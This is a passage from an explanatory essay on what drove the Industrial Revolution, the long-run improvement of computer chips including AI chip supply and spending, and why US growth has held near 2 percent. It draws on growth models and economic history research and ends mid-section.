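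Steam power took even longer to have a large effect. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 British steam engines had a combined power of only about 165,000 horsepower, and until then industry got more power from water than from steam. Crafts finds that steam raised productivity most in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after the patent. An economist measuring British productivity in 1800 could easily have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

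### Galor and Weil's case for inevitability

In Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, the transition has to come eventually. Their model starts from the same feedback between people and ideas as Kremer's and adds the choices that parents make about schooling. Economists call this approach unified growth theory, because a single model covers the long stagnation, the take-off and modern growth. It works as follows:

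1. Technology improves slowly even if nobody goes to school, and it improves faster when there are more people. Families use the gains to raise more children, so population grows while income stays near subsistence.
2. Population eventually becomes large enough for technology to change noticeably within a lifetime. Children can no longer learn everything they need by watching their parents, so schooling becomes worth its cost.
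3. Educated people improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable again.
4. At first, higher incomes allow parents to have more children as well as educate them, and population growth speeds up. As technology changes faster still, parents choose fewer children with more schooling.
5. Population growth then absorbs less of the gain from new technology, and income per person keeps rising.

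The fourth step depends on parents' time. Once income is safely above subsistence, the number of children per parent is γ / (τ + s), where γ is the share of time parents spend on children, τ is the share each child takes without schooling, and s is the extra share schooling takes. Suppose γ is 30 percent and an unschooled child takes 20 percent of one parent's time. Each parent then has 1.5 children, or three per couple, and the population grows by half in a generation. If schooling takes another 10 percent, each parent has one child and the population stays constant.

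In the model, the take-off is inevitable because stagnation eventually stops being stable. A small population always settles into slow progress and no schooling. A medium-sized one can settle into either slow or fast progress, so a lucky run of inventions might start the take-off early. Above a certain size, only fast progress is stable. The population keeps growing slowly, so it must eventually reach that size, and luck affects only when the take-off happens.

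The later steps fit the evidence well. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, while those born between 1897 and 1906 averaged 9.1. Yearly births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. In western Europe, population grew two thirds as fast as output between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth as fast between 1929 and 1990.

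The earlier steps are harder to accept. If people born decades after the Industrial Revolution's first machines had so little schooling, then schooling can't have started it, so the initial push has to come from population. But China's far larger population had not been enough to start fast growth there. Galor and Weil describe a single economy with no regions, so they could reply that only the size of the whole connected world matters. Galor has since extended the theory to explain differences between countries by forces in the distant past. Even so, the inevitability comes from assuming that technology always improves at least a little and that more people always speed it up. If progress can stop altogether while population levels off, a society may never reach the critical population size.

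### Inventions that several people made

The older argument for inevitability comes from sociologists who counted inventions. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes their list, in which five men had a claim to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961. He also observed that scholars had been noticing this pattern independently since the early nineteenth century.

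Later research added many more examples. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a reaping machine between 1786 and 1831, and that seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count of 23 people who made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison.

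Ogburn and Thomas posed their conclusion as a question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" It probably was, but only because railways and electric motors already existed. Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. No count of parallel inventions can show that either condition had to arise. The cases in the 1922 list date from 1420 to 1901, and for most of that time Europe already had printing, a growing body of science and many people looking for useful inventions.

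Kelly concedes that a convincing proof would require running history again. Wars have provided something a little like this by cutting scientists off from each other. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy work fell by 85 percent from its pre-war level. The topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had hardly explored. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet colleagues had done extensive work on it.

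These cases suggest that separated communities make different discoveries, at least in the details. But American mathematicians didn't publish noticeably more papers, or more influential ones, once they had access to the Soviet work, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results. Both had also inherited the same science before they separated, so the wars show what people do with shared science but give no evidence about how often a society would develop that science in the first place.

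### Inventions that came late

If inventions were inevitable once their ingredients existed, none should arrive long afterwards. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* sensibly proposes that a delay needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and had a market. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light, powerful engine. Engineers had one by about 1880, so the Wright brothers' 1903 flight was perhaps fifteen years late.

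Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate when a wide range of inventions first became feasible. Most could not have come much earlier. Among the exceptions, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, while canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, came fairly late. Surgeons and their patients had strong reasons to want anaesthesia, so strong demand does not guarantee a quick invention.

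The spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, was one of the machines that began the Industrial Revolution. It too may have been invented later than it could have been. Econlib, an economics website, describes its inventor, James Hargreaves, as a tinkerer whose machine relied on no broader scientific principle. Crafts calculates that the jenny would have been profitable at a wage that England had reached by 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves built it.

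This counts against the view that people quickly invent whatever is feasible and profitable. Most inventions do come quickly, but a delay to a single important one can last as long as the stagnation that pessimists fear today. Still, someone did eventually invent the jenny, so the delay is evidence for a late Industrial Revolution rather than for none at all.

### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the decisive machines came from Britain because developing them was profitable only there. British wages were high, capital was cheap and coal was very cheap, so machines that used capital and energy to save labour were worth more there than in countries with cheap labour, such as China. Allen estimates that a spinning jenny bought in the 1770s earned a return of 38 percent in England and 2.5 percent in France, but lost 5.2 percent in India.

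If those figures are right, Britain's lead wasn't luck. But Crafts finds that the jenny would have been profitable even at French wages if French buyers could have bought it at the English price, and that it would surely have been profitable in Philadelphia. High wages also don't make labour expensive if the workers produce more, and the English writer Arthur Young argued in 1790 that they often did. The jenny would have been profitable in 1650 too, so favourable prices cannot explain why Hargreaves succeeded more than a century later. Allen's argument is better at explaining why British manufacturers bought machines than why inventors made them in the 1760s.

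In *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, Naudé (2026) puts more weight on coal, which had become England's main fuel by the mid-seventeenth century. Naudé suggests that the Industrial Revolution was mainly a revolution in energy, and that coal saved enough labour to give people time for science and education.

The timing suggests that coal did not trigger the Industrial Revolution, since England burned it for more than a century without fast growth, and steam engines added little to growth before 1830. Coal could still have been essential later. If a shortage of energy limited pre-industrial incomes, as Broadberry and colleagues think, Britain could hardly have raised incomes so far above that limit using only water, wood and muscle.

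### Mokyr on useful knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr explains the transition by a change in how people handled knowledge. He distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to do something, from propositional knowledge, which is knowing why it works. A brewer with a good recipe has the first kind, and a chemist who understands fermentation has the second.

Before the Industrial Revolution, the craftsmen who knew most of the techniques and the philosophers who knew most of the theories seldom learned from each other. Inventors therefore wasted effort on impossible projects, such as perpetual motion machines, and could not easily tell how to improve techniques that worked. From the sixteenth century, scientists began to insist on exact measurement and repeatable experiments. Engineers could then use discoveries about air pressure and vacuums to improve the steam engine,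 and better instruments in turn helped scientists.

Mokyr adds two requirements. Britain had many skilled craftsmen who could turn a drawing into a working machine. It was also fairly open to change, partly because Parliament gave competing interests a place to bargain instead of letting privileged groups block new methods. Behind all this was a belief that people could use knowledge to improve their lives, which Mokyr calls a culture of growth.

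Crafts finds the institutional explanation attractive but notes that nobody has shown how much British institutions improved or how much the improvement contributed to the Industrial Revolution. British governments were also far from enlightened in practice. They refused to fund primary schools, regulated the railways badly, and kept company law restrictive well into the nineteenth century.

The jenny is another difficulty for Mokyr, because it owed nothing to science. But his theory mainly explains why improvements kept coming, when earlier bursts of invention had died out, and it doesn't require science to have produced the first machines. Steelmakers, for example, made progress once they understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. Mokyr's explanation therefore complements Allen's well. In the combined account, wages and prices created a demand for machines, and useful knowledge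 allowed inventors to keep meeting it. Mokyr's explanation also makes the transition look less specifically British, because much of Europe shared the new science.

### Why one event proves so little

Nearly all these explanations start from the fact that Britain was first and look for something special about Britain. Crafts rejects this approach in *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975, published in a journal in 1977). To learn which conditions cause industrial revolutions, researchers would need many countries that might have had one independently. They have only one case, because every later country could copy Britain. Any feature of eighteenth-century England can therefore look like a cause, including some that may have slowed industrialization.

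Crafts compares the contest between England and France to a football match. Walsall, a minor club, once beat Arsenal 2–0 in the FA Cup, but that doesn't mean Walsall was the better team. Similarly, France might have been more likely than England to produce the decisive inventions in cotton-spinning, even though England produced them.

Suppose that each year from 1700, France had a 2 percent chance of making those inventions and England had a 1 percent chance. The probability that at least one of them would succeed within a century is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. England would come first about a third of the time. An industrial revolution can therefore be almost certain even when its location is a matter of luck. This is why Crafts wants historians to separate the question "why England?" from the question "why the eighteenth century?"

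The argument also works against optimists. If the combined chance for all countries was only 0.1 percent a year, the probability of success within a century was about 10 percent. A single success in the 1760s is compatible with a chance that low or with a higher one. So one event can't show that the transition was likely to happen somewhere by 1800, or that Britain was the most likely place.

Crafts's argument is less convincing for the whole run of British successes than for cotton-spinning alone. Watt in steam, Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton in textiles, Henry Cort in iron and George Stephenson in railways all worked in Britain. If each breakthrough had been equally likely to come from Britain or France, the chance of all five being British would have been 1 in 32.

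That figure exaggerates Britain's advantage, since historians chose these names because they already knew where industry had grown, and each success made another in the same country more likely. Britain probably did have an advantage, but France also had plenty of inventors, who produced the hot-air balloon, canning and the Jacquard loom. French industrial output per head may have grown faster than Britain's during the eighteenth century.

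### The 2025 Nobel prize and its warning

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the 2025 economics prize for work on these questions. Half went to Mokyr for identifying the prerequisites of sustained growth through technological progress (*Press release*, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a theory of creative destruction, the process in which new products drive out old ones.

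In their 1992 model, a firm with the best version of a product earns high profits until a rival improves on it. Firms fund research in the hope of earning those profits. Naudé gives the growth rate as a × ln γ, where a is the average number of improvements per year and γ is the factor by which each one raises quality. If an improvement of 10 percent arrives every five years, growth is 0.2 × ln 1.1, or 1.9 percent a year. If established firms block half of the improvements, growth falls to just under 1 percent.

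John Hassler, who chaired the prize committee, warned that growth "cannot be taken for granted" and that societies could fall back into stagnation. The Nobel Prize account mentions four threats: a few companies dominating the market, restrictions on academic freedom, knowledge that spreads only within regions, and groups that block change because they expect to lose from it. Each could affect several drivers of growth at once. The committee doesn't estimate how likely these threats are, so its warning is a reason to look after institutions rather than a forecast of stagnation.

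Naudé thinks the prizewinners' work depends on even more conditions than the committee admits. The seven Naudé lists include patents, well-judged competition policy, a constant share of people doing research, and new ideas that are no harder to find than old ones. If growth needed all seven and each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, they would all hold less than half the time.

British history suggests that this list is too strict. Patents gave inventors uncertain protection until the 1830s and were very expensive until 1852, but growth had already begun by then. So some of the seven conditions must be helpful rather than necessary, or at least have substitutes.

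More broadly, Naudé complains that all three prizewinners treat growth as the purpose of innovation and neglect energy and the natural world. He also argues that Mokyr underestimates how much the seizure of common land, and later of colonies, helped to start British industry. Whether growth is desirable is a separate question from whether it will continue. The neglect of energy is more relevant here, because a theory based only on ideas could leave out a physical reason for growth to stop.

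### Which parts depended on luck

The individual inventions were the part of the transition most likely to have happened anyway. By the late eighteenth century, so many people in Europe were working on the same problems that the death of any one inventor would usually have delayed an invention by only a few years. A few inventions, such as the spinning jenny, might have taken much longer, but other spinning machines appeared within a few years of the jenny, and manufacturers could have built an industry on those.

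The Industrial Revolution could probably have started elsewhere, though Britain's coal, craftsmen and wages gave it a better chance than most countries. France, the Low Countries and the United States had some of the same advantages. Without Britain, industrialization might have come a few decades later or developed through other industries.

But these countries traded with each other, and their people read the same books and relied on the same science. A conquest or religious reaction that crushed European science before 1700 could have prevented an industrial revolution both in Britain and in the countries that might have taken its place. It is much less clear that the rest of the world would then have combined experimental science, skilled craftsmen, large markets and tolerance of change. In Mokyr's account, several of these were necessary together, so the absence of any one of them would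 have prevented the Industrial Revolution, rather than leaving other causes to produce it.

Growth became more secure once it had spread. By the middle of the nineteenth century, engineers in several countries could build and improve the new machines, so a disaster in Britain alone would no longer have ended growth. Before then, if the estimates for Kaifeng and the Netherlands are right, the richest places in the world had gone more than six hundred years without a lasting rise in income. Nobody knows how much longer that would have lasted if Europe had been different in 1700.

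## Computer chips and the research needed to keep them improving

Few technologies since the Industrial Revolution have improved as fast or for as long as computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the price of computation fell by a factor of hundreds of billions in the 60 years after 1940, which means it halved about every year and a half. Engineers replaced the underlying technology three times during that period, and the price kept falling.

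Around 1940, calculating machines used relays, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Vacuum tubes did the same job much faster because they had no moving parts, but they were bulky, used a lot of power and often burned out. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes. Engineers at Bell Labs built the first transistor, a switch made of solid semiconductor, in 1947. By the early 1960s, manufacturers were putting several transistors on one piece of silicon, called an integrated circuit or chip.

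### What Moore's law predicts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. Ten years later he lengthened the doubling time to two years, as Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* recounts. People now call this revised version Moore's law. It implies growth of about 41 percent a year, or 32-fold in a decade, compared with 1,024-fold under the original.

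Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed or price. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power, so people came to expect all of these gains together.

Chip companies also used Moore's law to plan ahead, which probably helped make it true. If a chip designer expects competitors to double their transistor counts in two years, it has to aim for the same, and equipment makers have to be ready to supply them all.

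### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Most technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a limit, which makes an S-curve on a graph. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate of performance is k × (1 − P/L), where P is current performance, L is the limit and k is the initial growth rate. Growth is nearly exponential while P is small compared with L. The growth rate falls to half its initial value when P reaches half of L, and approaches zero as P nears L.

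A series of S-curves can still produce lasting exponential growth. Suppose a new technology takes over every ten years, and the first levels off at a performance of 100, the second at 10,000 and the third at 1,000,000. The best available performance then grows 100-fold per decade, or 58 percent a year, even though every technology levels off.

This works only if each limit is a constant multiple of the last and successors arrive at regular intervals. If the limits were 100, 200, 300 and so on, growth would fall to about 1 percent a year by the tenth technology. If each limit were still 100 times the last but each successor took twice as long to arrive as the one before, growth would fall from 58 percent a year to 26 percent and then 12 percent.

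Computing switched to a new kind of device three times in about twenty years, which is good evidence that several technical routes can lead to the same capability. But computers have relied on integrated circuits for the sixty years since. Engineers have changed many of the materials and methods used in chips, and these changes might count as smaller S-curves, but no new kind of device has replaced the integrated circuit.

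### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned this pattern into a general law, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his argument that individual technologies level off but each builds on those before it, so technology as a whole follows a series of ever steeper S-curves. Kurzweil traces the law back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

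One objection is that computing is a hand-picked example. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about a billion-fold in sixty years, while output per person growing at 2 percent a year rises only 3.3-fold over the same period. The gap is large partly because most production needs many things besides computation. If a bakery spends 2 percent of its budget on computing and the price of computing halves, its total costs fall by 1 percent.

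A smooth trend line can also make a future look inevitable when nobody knows how it would come about. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge argued that a technological singularity was more certain than the process that would cause it.

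Fisher and Severini add that belief in such a future pressures companies and states to get there first. This pressure can keep a trend going, as it probably did with Moore's law, but then the trend also depends on people continuing to believe in it.

### Testing the trends on many technologies

Farmer and Lafond provide a better test than any single example. They collected cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The other 13 included petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity. These are some of the average rates:

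| Technology | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57 percent |
| Hard disks | 44 percent |
| Transistors | 39 percent |
| Memory chips | 36 percent |
| Solar panels | 10 percent |
| Polystyrene | 6 percent |
| Beer (Japan) | 3 percent |
| Milk (United States) | 2 percent |

The median technology among the 53 got cheaper by about 7 percent a year. Only five got cheaper by more than 12 percent a year, and four of those were types of computer or electronic hardware. Steady exponential improvement is therefore common, but it is rarely as fast as in computing.

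Farmer and Lafond tested how well such trends predict the future by choosing various past dates and forecasting later costs from only the few years of data before each date. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew the further ahead they forecast, as they would if each year's cost change were the average trend plus a random shock that permanently affected costs. In the longest forecasts, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

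Using 38 years of transistor data, their formula predicts that costs will fall about 22,000-fold over the next 20 years, with a standard error of roughly a factor of six either way. Even a large error would leave transistors far cheaper than they are now. But for a technology whose costs fall by only 2 or 3 percent a year, random shocks could easily cancel the whole gain.

In these forecasts, progress depends only on time. The main alternative is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. *How well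 do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

The two laws performed alike because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling equals a 20 percent fall every three years. Researchers would need many technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially to tell the laws apart, and Nagy and colleagues had almost none. The data therefore show that costs keep falling while production grows, but not what happens when that growth stops.

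### How much research each doubling takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing the research spending of chip and equipment companies by the wage of skilled workers. Chips improved at about the same rate throughout, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 percent a year. They found that research productivity fell in the wider economy too.

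Whether chip researchers have become more productive depends on how one counts progress. Doubling the transistors on Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, would have added about 2,300, while doubling those on a leading AI chip today would add more than 100 billion. Each researcher now contributes far more transistors than before. But Moore's law requires growth at a constant percentage rate, and the relevant measure of whether that can continue is the effort per doubling.

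If the chip industry had kept the same number of researchers, the doublings it achieved in 43 years would have taken more than 200 years, by a rough calculation. This assumes that doublings came every two years, that each was harder than the last by a constant percentage, and that the work was 18 times harder by the end.

Heat is part of the difficulty. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors were so useful. If engineers shrink a transistor to 70 percent of its width and length, and cut its voltage by the same proportion, it can switch about 40 percent faster while using half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

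This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further made the leakage worse. Without a lower voltage, a chip with twice as many transistors running 40 percent faster would use twice the power. Manufacturers mostly stopped raising processor speeds and put several processors on each chip instead. Moore's law continued, but programmers had to divide their programs into parallel tasks to get the full benefit.

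Chip factories have also become expensive. An advanced one now costs around $20 billion, and an industry rule of thumb called Rock's law holds that the cost of a factory doubles every four years. Few companies can afford that, so only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try to make the most advanced chips, down from about two dozen companies in the early 2000s.

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their smallest features. Computing once had several technologies and many manufacturers to fall back on, but a war or earthquake in Taiwan could now stop most production of the leading chips.

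### Gains per dollar and gains from spending more

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is down from about sixfold in 2023, but still much faster than Moore's law. The growth comes from both better chips and greater spending, which can be separated using Epoch AI's sales data. The table compares the last quarter of 2025 with two earlier quarters, adjusted for inflation.

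| Starting quarter | Increase in spending | Increase in performance per dollar | Increase in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 16 times | 2.5 times | 40 times |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 6.6 times |

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth since early 2023 and about half of the growth since early 2024, measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply. Quarterly spending has risen from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion since early 2023.

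Chip performance per dollar has still risen quickly since 2023, by about 49 percent a year, which is close to the average rate between 1940 and 2000. But it barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Performance growth in the largest AI installations is split similarly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes it about equally to the number of chips and the performance of each chip, which both increase by a factor of 1.6 each year.

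Some of the technical gains are ending. AI developers found that their models could work with less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of calculations a chip can do per second. Going from 32 bits to 4 allowed three such doublings, but there is little room to go further. (Epoch AI adjusts its figures on performance per dollar for this, so they describe other improvements.)

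The next generation of chips also looks like a smaller improvement. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for running AI agents, a task that depends heavily on memory. By these estimates, Nvidia's GB300 is eight times as powerful as the older H200, while the coming VR200 should be about 2.2 times as powerful as the GB300. These figures are theoretical, and in one test the GB300 achieved only about half its predicted output.

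### What would happen if AI demand fell

Demand alone can't make a technology improve like this. People have bought enormous amounts of coal for 150 years, yet Farmer and Lafond find no long-term fall in its price after inflation. Transistors were unusual because engineers could keep making them smaller, and smaller ones worked better. That made the improvement possible, but companies still had to pay for 18 times as much research and ever more expensive factories, which they could do because sales kept growing. The trend therefore depends on both physics and demand, and only demand could disappear quickly.

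Computing has survived changes in demand before. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games. Gamers had unknowingly paid to develop the kind of hardware AI needed. If AI companies bought fewer chips, people would still want games, phones and ordinary data centres.

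These markets might not support the current pace, however. Big cloud companies' investment was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so they could not keep increasing their investment indefinitely without outside finance.

In a slump, performance per dollar would keep growing at the same rate under the generalised Moore's law, but under Wright's law that growth would slow even if sales merely stopped growing. Suppose total production to date has been doubling every year, so that the latest year accounts for half of it. If yearly production then stays constant, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that four, and the next eight. The rising cost of research makes Wright's prediction more plausible, because companies with flat revenue could not keep adding researchers.

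Buyers might not notice at first if chip research slowed. Nvidia earns high profit margins on its chips, and weaker demand would probably force it to cut prices, so computing could still become cheaper for a few years.

Even a severe slump would not undo the gains already made. If quarterly spending on AI chips fell back to its early 2023 level, the industry would sell a sixteenth as much computing power as at the end of 2025, but still 2.5 times as much as in early 2023. The chips already in data centres would also keep working.

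## Steady growth in the United States since 1870, and its recent slowdown

In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), the economist Charles Jones shows that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, an almost twentyfold increase. Growth was faster in some decades than in others, but even the Great Depression pushed the economy off this path only temporarily. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all spread through the economy during this period without permanently changing the growth rate, even though a desktop computer now gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s.

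### Two explanations for the steady rate

One explanation is that some underlying force holds the growth rate steady, whichever technology is leading. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out that it would be an incredible coincidence if the effects of every war, depression and economic policy since the nineteenth century had cancelled out. If such a force exists, the failure of one technology should hardly matter, because the force would keep growth steady through other technologies.

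Jones raises the gloomier possibility in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the great inventions kept growth from slowing. On this view, each technology's boost to the economy faded, but the next technology arrived in time to replace it. AI might then only keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer, and without AI or something comparable, growth would fall.

The growth record fits both explanations, because it can't show what would have happened without electricity. It also covers a single country, which economists study partly because it stayed at the frontier. Japan looked equally secure for a time, but its output per person reached 86 percent of the American level in 1995 and then fell to about 75 percent over the next two decades. To choose between the explanations, we need to know what produced the 2 percent growth.

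### The semi-endogenous growth model

The leading candidate for a deep force is the supply of new ideas. As in Kremer's model, any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number per person.

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, builds this into what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Growth comes from research, which is part of the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. It has two main equations:

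output per person = A^σ × (1 − s)

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers and s is the share of people who do research instead of producing goods. The exponent σ measures how much ideas raise output, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. As in the later version of Kremer's model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

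Ideas can grow at a constant rate only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this means that λ × n must equal β times the growth rate of A. The long-run growth rate of output per person is therefore:

long-run growth = σ × λ × n / β

The share of people who do research can rise for decades, but it can't exceed 100 percent. In the long run, n is therefore the growth rate of the population. The relevant population is that of all the countries that produce ideas, since Luxembourg's economy also grows because of what researchers in other countries invent.

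Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the United States if λ is 1. Suppose σ is also 1:

| Growth in the number of researchers | Long-run growth in output per person |
|---|---|
| 4 percent a year | 1.3 percent a year |
| 1 percent a year | 0.3 percent a year |
| None | Falls towards zero |

In the last case, growth slows without technology reaching a limit. If growth started at 1.3 percent a year and the number of researchers stayed constant, the rate would halve after about 26 years and be below 0.3 percent after a century. Technology would then be at about 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.6 times if growth had stayed at 1.3 percent. If the number of researchers shrank, growth could eventually end.

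Educating researchers better can only temporarily substitute for adding more of them. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, four extra years raise productivity by about 22 percent. This is a one-time gain, and repeating it would take another four years of school.

In the model, the underlying source of growth doesn't depend on any particular technology but on a rising number of people looking for ideas. This only partly supports optimism, because that number can stop rising.

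### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The main evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the source of the earlier figures on chip research. It found the same pattern in the American economy as a whole, where research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity has been flat or falling. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, but research on them increased 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Research on cancer and heart disease also fits the pattern.

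Computer chips are the most famous example but also the mildest. Jones gives a β of only 0.2 for chips, compared with 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The 18-fold rise in chip research made chips roughly a million times denser, while a similar rise in crop research less than doubled yields.

This evidence all measures the number of ideas by the growth that followed. Asterisk illustrates the problem with an example from farming. If researchers develop excellent new seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the research looks unproductive.

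Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore count patents instead. They linked American patents to census records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021, so they could test separately whether research produces ideas and whether ideas produce growth. By the 2010s, firms got about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research as in the late 1970s.

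Firms might have been patenting smaller inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted how often other firms cited the patents and how many patents were "breakthroughs", meaning that their text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures were higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell back.

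The link between ideas and growth did not weaken either. In the first five-year period, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. But the part of growth that all firms shared, after allowing for their own patents, fell.

Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily between firms. Similarly, research cited in Asterisk finds that less productive firms have gained market share and that lagging firms have become less likely to catch up with the leaders.

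Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and the most valuable ideas may go unpatented. The two studies also measure different things. As with transistors, each researcher can add more ideas than before while the total grows by a smaller percentage. For example, if the stock of ideas doubles but each researcher adds only 1.5 times as many a year as before, growth with the same number of researchers falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

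The patent evidence is therefore compatible with a β between 0 and 1, but hard to reconcile with a β of 3, which implies that each researcher now adds fewer ideas even in absolute terms. Fort and colleagues also found that the total stock of patents was growing faster than before, which is further evidence against a general shortage of ideas.

Bloom and colleagues are right that each percentage point of growth now takes much more research. Fort and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a shortage of ideas is the whole cause. The cause matters for future growth because governments can do something about weak competition but not about a lack of things left to discover.

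### Growth from sources that cannot last

Jones has also worked out where American growth since the 1950s came from. These are the contributions to the 2 percent:

| Source | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A rising share of effort going into research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed the whole economy |
| More education per worker | 0.5 | Years of schooling have nearly stopped rising |
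| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | The gain ends once people and money are in the right places |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed everyone |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts only while the population grows |

Only the last source, about 15 percent of the total, can continue indefinitely in the model, and only if the population keeps growing.

Education contributed so much because the average worker gained almost a year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, and each year raises productivity by about 6 percent. Recent generations have gained much less. Investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent recently. Another sixfold rise would take it to 36 percent of GDP, and a third such rise would take it above 100 percent.

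Better use of talent came largely from removing barriers. The share of American doctors, lawyers and managers who were white men fell from 94 percent in 1960 to 60 percent by 2010.

The exact split is uncertain. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones 2014), an earlier version of this exercise, attributed more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to education and research alone. The newer estimate is 60 percent. In both estimates, most of the growth comes from sources that must eventually run out.

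That could take a long time. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently few Chinese or Indian people could contribute to research at the frontier. Women were 12 percent of American inventors in 2020, up from 4 percent in 1976. The number of researchers could therefore keep growing for decades even if the world's population didn't.

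These figures suggest that several temporary increases happened to add up to steady growth of 2 percent, rather than one permanent force holding it there. Growth wasn't overdetermined, because none of these increases could have produced 2 percent alone. The figures don't show that growth depended on particular inventions either, since the model treats all ideas as interchangeable.

### Weak links

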